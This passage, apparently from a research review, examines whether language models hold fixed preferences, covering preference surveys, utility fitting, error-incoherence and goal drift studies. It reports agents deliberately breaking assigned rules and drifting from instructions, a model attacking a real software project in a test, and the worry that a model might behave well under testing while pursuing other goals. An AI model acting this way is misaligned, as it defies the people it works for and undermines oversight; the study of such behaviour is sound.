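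If the tuned model gave the first reply only 60% of the time, tuning might just have had less effect on prompts of that kind. A rate of 30% would be much harder to explain, because the preference would have reversed. An analyst who attributed the reversal to some feature of the prompt would have to test that explanation on a third prompt, as with noise in the tea and coffee example.

Few replies make sense after many different prompts, so the experimenter would need choices that recur, such as whether to admit a mistake or hide it. Forced-choice surveys, which offer a model the same outcomes in many pairings, provide such choices. The prompts should differ in topic, wording and the model's role, and in some of them the training reward should favor a different choice from likely substitutes such as brevity. The experimenter could then fit one shared reward to all the contexts and a separate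 reward to each, and compare how well the two approaches predict held-out choices. If the reward is the same everywhere, the shared one should predict at least as well, because it is fitted to more data.

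## Forced-choice surveys of language models' preferences

A forced-choice survey describes two outcomes to a language model and asks it to pick one. The data look much like Brown and Young's records of which object a maze agent reached first, except that the model only names the outcome it prefers and doesn't act to reach it.

### From answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known survey of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They used short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. Each question presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, and the model had to answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which implied state it would prefer.

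The researchers asked a model each question 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often it chose each outcome. The 500 outcomes form about 125,000 pairs, so the researchers tested only about 9,000 of them. A program chose the pairs during the survey, favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had appeared in few questions so far.

To turn the answers into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and assumes that the language model picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

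$$\Pr(\text{picks } x) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}},$$

where Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both variances are 1. The probability is Φ(1/√2), or 76%. If a third outcome z has a mean of −1 and the same variance, the model should choose y over z 76% of the time and x over z 92% of the time. As with the maze agents' scores, no set of means could fit the answers if it usually chose z over x instead.

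Boltzmann rationality is similar, giving a 73% chance of choosing the higher-utility outcome when the utility gap is 1 and β is 1, but it doesn't give each outcome its own variance. Separate variances let the fit allow for steady answers about some outcomes and erratic answers about others. The answers don't fix the units of utility, just as choices don't fix β and the reward scale separately, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predictions the same.

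Presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders stops a habit of answering "A" from distorting the ranking. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, so every outcome gets the same fitted utility. But this also hides a violation of the fixed-utility assumption, because the habit looks like indifference in the results.

### The strongest case for a single utility function

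Mazeika and colleagues surveyed 23 models and found that the larger ones behaved more like agents with a utility function. For example, the larger models were more decisive. On average, GPT-4o gave its more common answer to a question 90.3% of the time. A program that answers at random would score 58.7%, because 20 random answers to a question seldom split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a rough sign of completeness, one of the axioms in the coherence theorems.

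A decisive model could still have inconsistent preferences, so the researchers also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

The fitted utilities correctly predicted GPT-4o's more common answer in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for the random program. Across the models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

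Those results concern only which outcome ranks higher. To test whether the sizes of the utilities are also meaningful, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility should value this lottery at the average of the utilities of its two outcomes. The difference between a lottery's fitted utility and this average was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. In other lotteries, the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be an average of the utilities of particular candidates winning, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them. The trend was weaker for these lotteries, with a correlation of −0.68.

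The survey was also repeated in six other languages, with reworded questions, with relabelled options and after long passages about software bugs, to check whether the utilities depended on how the questions were asked. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little. This is direct evidence for the fixed-utility assumption, because one function fits the answers in several contexts. However, these changes were meant to be irrelevant to the choices, so the results don't show whether the function would still hold if the model had a different role or a task to complete.

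The fitted function is also complex, with a mean and a variance for every outcome, so 500 outcomes require 1,000 numbers. Like the utility over drink and room in the tea and coffee example, it predicts nothing about an outcome until the model has been asked about that outcome. A high score on new pairs of familiar outcomes doesn't require a sophisticated agent either. Brown and Young's small maze agents reached 89.7% on a similar test, excluding near-ties.

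One of Mazeika and colleagues' own results conflicts with the standard form of the assumption, which has agents discount future rewards exponentially. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly. A model with a hyperbolic curve might, for example, divide each sum by 1 plus 0.2 for every month of delay. It would then prefer $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, which is worth only $917 to it. But it would prefer $1,100 in 13 months, worth $306, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $294. After 12 months, it would reverse that choice and prefer the $1,000. The survey didn't test whether models actually reverse their choices in this way.

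### What the prompt leaves open

Mazeika and colleagues' most widely discussed claim is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked about different numbers of people from each country and fitted the curve

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b,$$

where N is the number of lives and each country has its own a and b. The exchange rate is the ratio of the two numbers at which the utilities are equal.

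A large exchange rate can come from a mild preference. If a is the same for both countries, ten American lives equal one Japanese life when the Japanese b is higher by a ln 10. Suppose all the variances are 1. If a is 0.5, the gap in b is 1.15, and the model chooses the Japanese lives over the same number of American ones 79% of the time. If a is 0.1, the gap is only 0.23, and the model chooses the Japanese lives 56% of the time. The exchange rate is ten to one in both cases. When a is small, the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, so it takes a large difference in numbers to offset even a slight preference.

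The question is also ambiguous. It asks about observations, so a model may reasonably judge each option as news. A report that doctors have saved 100 people from a disease also means that at least 100 people had it. A model that valued everyone equally might prefer such a report from a country where the disease was already known to be common over one from a country where it wasn't, because the first would add less bad news. The fitted utilities would then reflect the model's beliefs about the two countries as well as its values.

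One critic reran part of the survey on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with prompts that also stated who would die under each option. The preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. The ranking of outcomes may therefore be more stable than the exchange rates, which depend on the sizes of the utilities. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also cites a study by Mikaelson and colleagues in which most models lacked a unified set of preferences when the trade-offs concerned AI itself.

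### Ladders of improving outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether models' preferences extend to variations on Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. For example, a model that prefers a mediocre generator to a holiday should also prefer an excellent generator to the holiday.

Ajayi and colleagues built 100 seven-step ladders. The fourth step of each was an outcome from the original survey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones by changing a single property, such as the quality of a generator. Ajayi and colleagues then shuffled each ladder's steps, had GPT-5.5 rank them, and kept only the ladders it ranked exactly as intended.

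They then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times. For each ladder and alternative, this gives a curve of seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, and each model produces 3,000 curves. A curve passes the strict test if it never dips:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7.$$

The table shows the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 and for Opus 4.6, along with softer measures of the same curves.

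| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never dip | Fit to a steady trend (R²) | Significant upward trend | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% | 0.854 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 58.2% | 0.928 | 76.8% | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | off | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% | 0.913 |
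| GPT-5.4 Standard | on | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% | 0.939 |
| Opus 4.6 | off | 76.0% | 0.930 | 63.5% | 0.942 |
| Opus 4.6 | on | 80.1% | 0.955 | 58.0% | 0.961 |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' preferences are. They also find no sign that coherence grows with size, since Mini's preferences were more coherent than Standard's with or without reasoning. This comparison is weak evidence, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which Ajayi and colleagues suggest might itself make preferences more coherent.

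The models distinguished better steps from worse ones. When Ajayi and colleagues asked them to choose between two steps of the same ladder, GPT-5.4 Standard picked the better one 99% of the time. So a model can prefer step five to step four when offered both, yet choose step four over some other option more often than it chooses step five over that option.

### Does the strict test punish noise?

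A curve fails the strict test if it dips at all. Suppose a model would choose one step 50% of the time and the next, better step 55% of the time. If its 20 answers were independent, the better step would score lower in about a third of such comparisons. With six steps up the ladder, a slowly rising curve would usually dip somewhere.

The less strict measures show that the models did respond to the ladders. R², which measures how closely a curve follows the best-fitting line that only rises or only falls, averaged 0.93 across all 16 model settings. A statistical test found a significant upward trend in 77% of curves. Ajayi and colleagues also used position on the ladder to predict held-out answers. The average AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, was 0.92, compared with 0.66 when they shuffled the steps.

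These measures also have weaknesses. A steadily falling curve gets a perfect R², even though the model's preferences run the wrong way. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time. Repeated answers are then nearly identical, so a test that treats them as independent will find significant trends too easily. Chance is a poor explanation for many of the dips, because when answers hardly vary, a dip usually means that the model changed its answer in at least one of the two orders.

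The strict test can also be too lenient, because flat curves pass. A model that always chose the alternative would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 had the highest share of curves that never dip but the lowest share with a significant upward trend, and its average win rate barely changed from the bottom of the ladder to the top. Turning on reasoning raised the strict score of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered the share of curves with a significant trend, so flatter curves may explain some of the apparent gain from reasoning. They probably don't explain all of it, because reasoning also improved R² and the held-out predictions.

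The Thurstonian model can itself produce dips. Suppose the alternative has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, step five has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and step six has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 4. Step five beats the alternative 76% of the time and step six only 70%, though step six has the higher mean. The curve fails the ladder test even though the utility function is fixed. Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy score would miss this dip because it records only which option wins more than half the time. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

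No fixed ranking can explain a dip in win rate that crosses 50%. If a model usually chooses step four over the alternative, usually chooses the alternative over step five, and prefers step five to step four, its preferences form a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues describe win rates as mostly close to 0 or 1, in which case many dips would cross 50%. They define one measure that counts repeated crossings and another that counts dips too large to be chance, but they report neither in their tables. Those results would be more informative about the fixed-utility assumption than the headline figures are.

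Some dips may also come from the ladders themselves. GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders to see whether each step changed only the intended property; 9 clearly passed, 22 clearly failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues did not exclude ladders for being inconclusive on this check. They acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

They also found that reasoning models did much better on ladders about life and species (89%) than on those about religion (43%) or personal freedom (39%). They take this as a sign that models have inherited society's disagreements about religion and personal freedom. But these categories contain only four, one and three ladders respectively, so a few badly written outcomes may explain the differences.

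### Preferred outcomes as prizes

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models their preferred outcomes in return for good work, to test whether fitted utilities affect anything besides survey answers.

They first surveyed seven recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, about saving people of different religions, people from different countries, and animals of different species, and about political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

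The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the prizes. The table shows this comparison and several others that used the same tasks and judges.

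| First text | Second text | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| preferred prize | dispreferred prize | 51.2% |
| added request for maximum effort | no such request | 76.8% |
| told it was "world-class" at the task | told it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| harmful prize | no prize | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from a preferred prize, while the request for effort reliably improved the text in 25 of them.

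Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the experiment could have missed an effect. Larger gaps in utility between the two prizes did not produce larger differences in quality. Texts written for a prize of saving 1,000 human lives were no better than texts written with no stated prize. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task. The models also weren't already doing their best, because the request for effort easily improved the baseline texts, and texts written for preferred prizes were no better than the baseline.

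### Inert preferences or an unconvincing prize?

The models may not have believed in the prize, though Ackerman gives two reasons to doubt this in *do llms have desires*, a post about the study. Harmful prizes offered in the same kind of prompt did change the models' work. The models' written reasoning also rarely expressed suspicion and much more often treated the competition as real.

The second reason is better evidence than the first. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and a phrase about bioweapons may trigger that training even if the model doesn't think the sponsor exists. Some models refused outright, and the researchers removed those cases. The lower quality of the remaining texts could be a weaker form of refusal. If so, it would show that the models reacted to the prize, but not that they expected their work to bring it about.

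Belief also matters because a prize is an incentive only if the model thinks better work makes winning more likely. If a model thinks extra effort would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, a prize worth 3 more units of utility adds only 0.03 units to the expected value of trying harder. Zhou and Ackerman did not measure what the models thought their chances were.

A third possibility is that the preferences are real but helpfulness outweighs them. Training rewards models for doing what the user asks. A translator who cares about pandas may still translate as carefully for a bank as for a wildlife charity. Similarly, a model could have one fixed utility function in which doing the task as requested counts for far more than the sponsor's plans. The request for effort would then work because it changes what the user is asking for. The survey would not measure this part of the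 utility function, because none of its questions compares helpfulness with the outcomes.

The post also describes a hint that the preferences affect the model's work. The largest gaps in utility had a significant effect, but only for political policies. The effect seems to have come from worse work for policies the model ranked low, not better work for those it ranked high. This was one result among many, so it needs a separate test.

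An analyst who took the fitted utilities as a model's goals, and assumed that the model would work harder for outcomes it ranked higher, would have made wrong predictions about all four tasks in the experiment. This shows that the utility function fitted to the models' survey answers leaves out whatever determined the quality of their writing, but the models may still have a fixed utility function.

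### Where survey answers do predict behaviour

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found that models' answers predicted some kinds of behaviour well. They tested five models from two unnamed developers on preferences among 72 entities a user might donate to. Rankings from paired choices closely matched the rankings the models gave directly, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

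In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two entities to support. Their advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When they had to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, their allocations correlated with those preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low.

This advice is close to the survey question, since asking which entity a user should fund is similar to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to draw on their own preferences. But the models were not told to act on those preferences, and a user could not know that they had influenced the advice.

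Slama and colleagues then had the models answer reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred. One of them answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. A third model showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches or breaking into computer systems, but they used only ten entities and could have missed a small effect.

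Survey answers predict advice much better than they predict performance. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may overwhelm other preferences once the model is working on a user's task. Alternatively, the rankings may reflect associations learned from text, which affect what a model says about an entity without giving it a reason to act. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do after thinking about its goals.

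A model's actions can also contradict its moral judgements. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test, although the model often judged such an attack harmful when asked separately.

### Fitting utilities to actions instead

If survey answers are a poor guide to what a model does, researchers can fit the utility function to its actions and test it on other actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this with three games in which private and shared interests conflict. In one game, players can contribute to a common fund. In another, a group can act to avert a shared risk, and in the third, players draw on a limited resource.

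Abels and colleagues' utility function has terms for the language model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Their behavioural model allows for discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous move, and random lapses. Without these allowances, poor planning might look like selfishness, much as Alice's procrastination looked like indifference under a model that assumed she acted optimally. They also gave the language models 15 standard tests of the same preferences, adapted from research on people.

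Preferences fitted to the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a fit to one game had some predictive value in the others. This is better evidence for a shared utility function than a high score on held-out survey questions, because the function has few terms and the games offer different moves. However, the games resemble one another more than they resemble most of what models do. And because Abels and colleagues fitted preferences and decision habits together, shared habits may explain some of the predictive value across games.

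They also told the models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, and the fitted preferences broadly followed these instructions. So the function that carries over between games describes a model in a particular role. A single function for the model as a whole would have to treat the instructions as part of the state, as with Murthy and colleagues' results on honesty and kindness.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), also start from decisions. They ask a model how likely each possibility is, record what it decides, and find which costs for different mistakes best explain its decisions. This avoids asking the model what it values, but it still depends on the probabilities the model reports. If those probabilities leave out information that affects its decisions, as they did in the paper's medical tests, the fitted costs will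 partly reflect the gap between the model's reported probabilities and the beliefs it acts on.

None of these experiments distinguishes a preference that has no effect on behavior from one that helpfulness outweighs. An experimenter could test for the difference by giving a model a decision that its instructions leave open. Suppose an agent is paying a company's bills, and the payment form requires it to round up the payment as a donation to one of two charities. The user has expressed no view, and either choice completes the task equally well. If the agent reliably picks the charity it ranked higher in a survey, the preference affects its actions when nothing competes with it. The experimenter could then make that charity slower or more expensive to select and see how much delay or expense the agent accepts, which would measure the strength of the preference relative to the task.

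## Whether behaviour stays consistent over repeated runs and long tasks

An agent choosing between two charities may donate to its preferred one in one run and the other in the next. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. In a long task, every action also changes what the model reads next. A fixed utility function is compatible with some, but not all, of this variation.

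### The same mistake or a different one

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into *bias*, the error in its average result, and *variance*, the spread of its results around that average. A model that makes the same mistake every time has only bias. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{Bias}_i^2 + \text{Variance}_i\right)},$$

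where i runs over the questions in a test.

Suppose a model passes a coding task in 6 of 10 runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the target is 1 and the model's average is 0.6. The squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so error-incoherence is 0.24/(0.16 + 0.24) = 0.6.

On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. Over many such tasks, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a success if the model tried again. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model is unreliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a different measure, outcome consistency, which is (2p − 1)² for a task with pass rate p. The two measures can move in the same direction:

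| Runs passed | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

A model that improves from 6 passes to 9 becomes more consistent, but its remaining errors become more "incoherent".

### What a fixed utility function allows

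Variation between runs doesn't by itself refute the fixed-utility assumption. An agent with one fixed utility function can pass a task only 6 times out of 10. Under Boltzmann rationality with β at 1, this happens if the successful action is worth 0.41 more to the agent than the unsuccessful one. On a 50-step task, an agent that chooses correctly 99% of the time at each step, and can't recover from a mistake, also succeeds in about 60% of runs.

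The pattern of variation within a run is more informative than the amount of variation. Suppose each run contains ten similar choices between A and B, and the agent picks A 60% of the time overall. An agent with one utility function and independent errors would make the same choice all ten times in fewer than 1% of runs. An agent that picked a goal at random at the start of each run, and then pursued it reliably, would do so in every run. Both agents have the same variance on any single choice. This test is harder to run on a language model because it can read its earlier choices and may repeat them, so the experimenter would need to hide or edit those choices.

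### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about an AI's own attitudes. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance there comes from the prompt rather than chance. They measured error on multiple-choice questions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared differences, but other measures gave similar results.

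Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each GPQA question and SWE-bench task into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. This can happen if, for example, a model's short attempts always pass one task and always fail another, while its long attempts pass each task half the time. Both sets pass 50% overall, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short attempts and 0.5 for the long ones.

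As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as consistent or became less so, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as learning the right objective faster than learning to pursue it reliably.

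Of these tests, the questions about attitudes come closest to testing preferences. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options, there was no correct answer against which to measure bias, so they measured how much numerical representations of the replies varied. The replies varied more when the models reasoned for longer. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample. But replies can differ in reasons or emphasis and still express the same preference, so this is only weak evidence of changing preferences.

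### Criticism and replies

The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a nearly perfect model whose rare errors are random counts as highly incoherent. Bias can also come from a lack of ability, so it needn't mean that the model has the wrong goal. A commenter added that randomising is the best strategy in many games. For example, a perfect rock–paper–scissors player makes unpredictable moves while always aiming to win.

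*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that length may matter because a long chain of reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. That would be a property of the questions, not the models. Making a single pass-or-fail task harder lowers its error-incoherence, so the result is not quite as obvious as another commenter claimed on the grounds that models make more mistakes on complex tasks.

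One member of the research team replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Another member defended the main argument, which is that a model consistently pursuing an unintended goal would show bias in its failures, so failures that are mostly variance are evidence against such a goal. This seems correct for an agent like the one in CoinRun, which runs to the right every time. It is less reassuring about a model that behaves well during tests in order to pursue its goal later, which is RobertM's worry. In their blog post, revised after the criticism, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of length their most robust finding and describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

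### When the model infers a different task

Some variation comes from unclear instructions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that tests agents on ordinary desktop software. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only 36% every time. The researchers then used the grading scripts to rewrite the instructions with explicit criteria for success. Separately, they made cosmetic changes to the screen that didn't affect the task. The table shows how often each model solved a task in all three runs.

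| Model | Original | Clearer instructions | Cosmetic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 55.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 35.5% |

The improvement suggests that the models had sometimes aimed at a reasonable outcome that the grader didn't accept. An observer who assumed that they always understood the task as the grader did would wrongly attribute these runs to carelessness or a different goal. The drops after cosmetic changes are harder to reconcile with a utility over outcomes, but only Claude's was statistically significant, and the change may have affected its ability to read the screen. Random token sampling explains only part of the inconsistency. When the researchers removed it from three smaller models, two became more consistent and one became less consistent, and all three still failed some tasks that they had solved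 in other runs.

### Drift in a trading simulation

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. The agent may drift because its goal has changed, because it has lost its instructions, or because it now interprets what the user wants differently. Repeating the instructions should help if the agent has lost them, and clarifying them should help if it has misread them.

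In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024 for goal drift. Each model managed a fictional investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received emails and news stories that pushed it towards the other goal. The main drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the model puts into suitable stocks. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

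With a short statement of the goal, drift scores reached 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift, so agents given the short statement had probably inferred a different task. An employee who gets repeated complaints from the fund's investors might also conclude that the firm's priorities have changed, unless the instructions rule that out.

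Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more after a longer temporary phase. Arike and colleagues tested three explanations:

- *Distance from the instructions.* They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared.
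- *Copying earlier behaviour.* They kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, as though the agent was continuing the pattern.
- *Weaker reasoning about the goal.* They had GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, take over after a temporary phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out, and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it did after its own temporary phase, and Claude drifted more. But these differences were usually not statistically significant, and GPT-4o mini still drifted much more than Claude.

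The evidence that copying causes the drift is only suggestive. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and an agent that copies gibberish can't trade at all, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing another goal. But if copying is the cause, these agents were acting partly from habit, and a utility function over profits and emissions would predict their behaviour poorly.

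### Drift inherited from another model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the original pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift from the profit goal over 30 trading quarters, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then gave each newer model the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

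The models still had the instruction in their prompt, but the transcript was also evidence about what the firm wanted. Once an agent drifts, the simulation sends messages praising the new direction, so a model that takes over may conclude that the firm has accepted the change. An experimenter could test this by removing the praise. If the model still continued the drift, copying the earlier behaviour would be a more likely explanation.

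In a similar handover after a temporary goal, many models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this failure to sell as drift because the agent had instructions to use its whole budget. At least in the handover after pressure, some of it was misunderstanding, since GPT-5 mini did much better when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

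Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profits for 15 quarters, then edited the original instructions to require lower emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. The models that continued failed to follow the edited instructions, but they did so by keeping their earlier goal, which is the opposite of drifting under pressure. They may not have detected the edit, or they may have given more weight to their earlier actions.

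Inherited drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, models had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest first, and most of the models recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes. Menon and colleagues suggest that the right action was clearer in this task because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

### Competing values and lost instructions

An agent can also depart from its instructions because they conflict with something it already values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and then 12 programming requests, with comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule was to save time by skipping a security check, the share of runs in which GPT-5 mini deliberately broke it rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth request. The model showed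 little drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

A change of goal is a poor explanation for this asymmetry. An agent with a fixed utility function might value both security and obedience, and each new warning could strengthen its belief that skipping the check is dangerous until security outweighs the rule. If so, showing the agent all the warnings before the first request should make it break the rule at once. If the violations still built up slowly, the number of steps would have an effect separate from that of the warnings.

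Models differ in which values prevail. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted from a privacy rule towards more useful data, whereas GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted towards privacy. Saebo and colleagues also found violations without pressure in some cases, but a second model that checked for deliberate violations didn't confirm them, so they may have been mistakes.

Agents on long tasks often replace old parts of the conversation with a summary to save space. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that these summaries can omit standing rules that agents reliably obeyed while the rules were visible. Keeping the rules in the text, which took about 47 tokens, brought violations back to 0%, although Chen also reports cases where this remedy fails. An observer who saw only the agent's actions could easily mistake the resulting violations for a new preference.

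*The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear link to the conversation filling the model's available memory.

### Persona drift in coding sessions

Long tasks can also change a model's answers to questions about itself. A model asked for its favourite programming language might deny having preferences in a new conversation but answer "Python" after hours of coding. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied this *persona drift* using 57 real coding-agent sessions. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. A judge model scored each answer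 from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled the usual manner of an AI assistant. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real transcript than after the filler. The transcript came from Claude, so for other companies' models this tested inherited behaviour, as the trading handovers did. An extension in September 2026 found a large shift of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, a smaller one for Claude Fable 5.1, and almost none for GPT-6.

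"Drift" is a slightly misleading name for these results, because across the 57 sessions the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Summarising the conversation made almost no difference, and a transcript from an unrelated session had a similar effect. The models therefore seem to respond to being in the middle of coding work rather than change gradually over hours. The size of the shift is uncertain, because ratings from five judge models differed even on its average direction. However, simple counts of features such as hedging phrases showed a similar change in the long session.

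This evidence matters for preference surveys because whether a model states a preference can depend on the preceding conversation, but it doesn't show that the preference changed. The score measures how freely the model expresses a preference, so a model that always chose Python and one that chose a different language each time could both score 0. Ding and colleagues could restore the model's usual manner with a short reminder, but the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, so its later answers are weak evidence of whether it had any.

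### Using the abilities a model has

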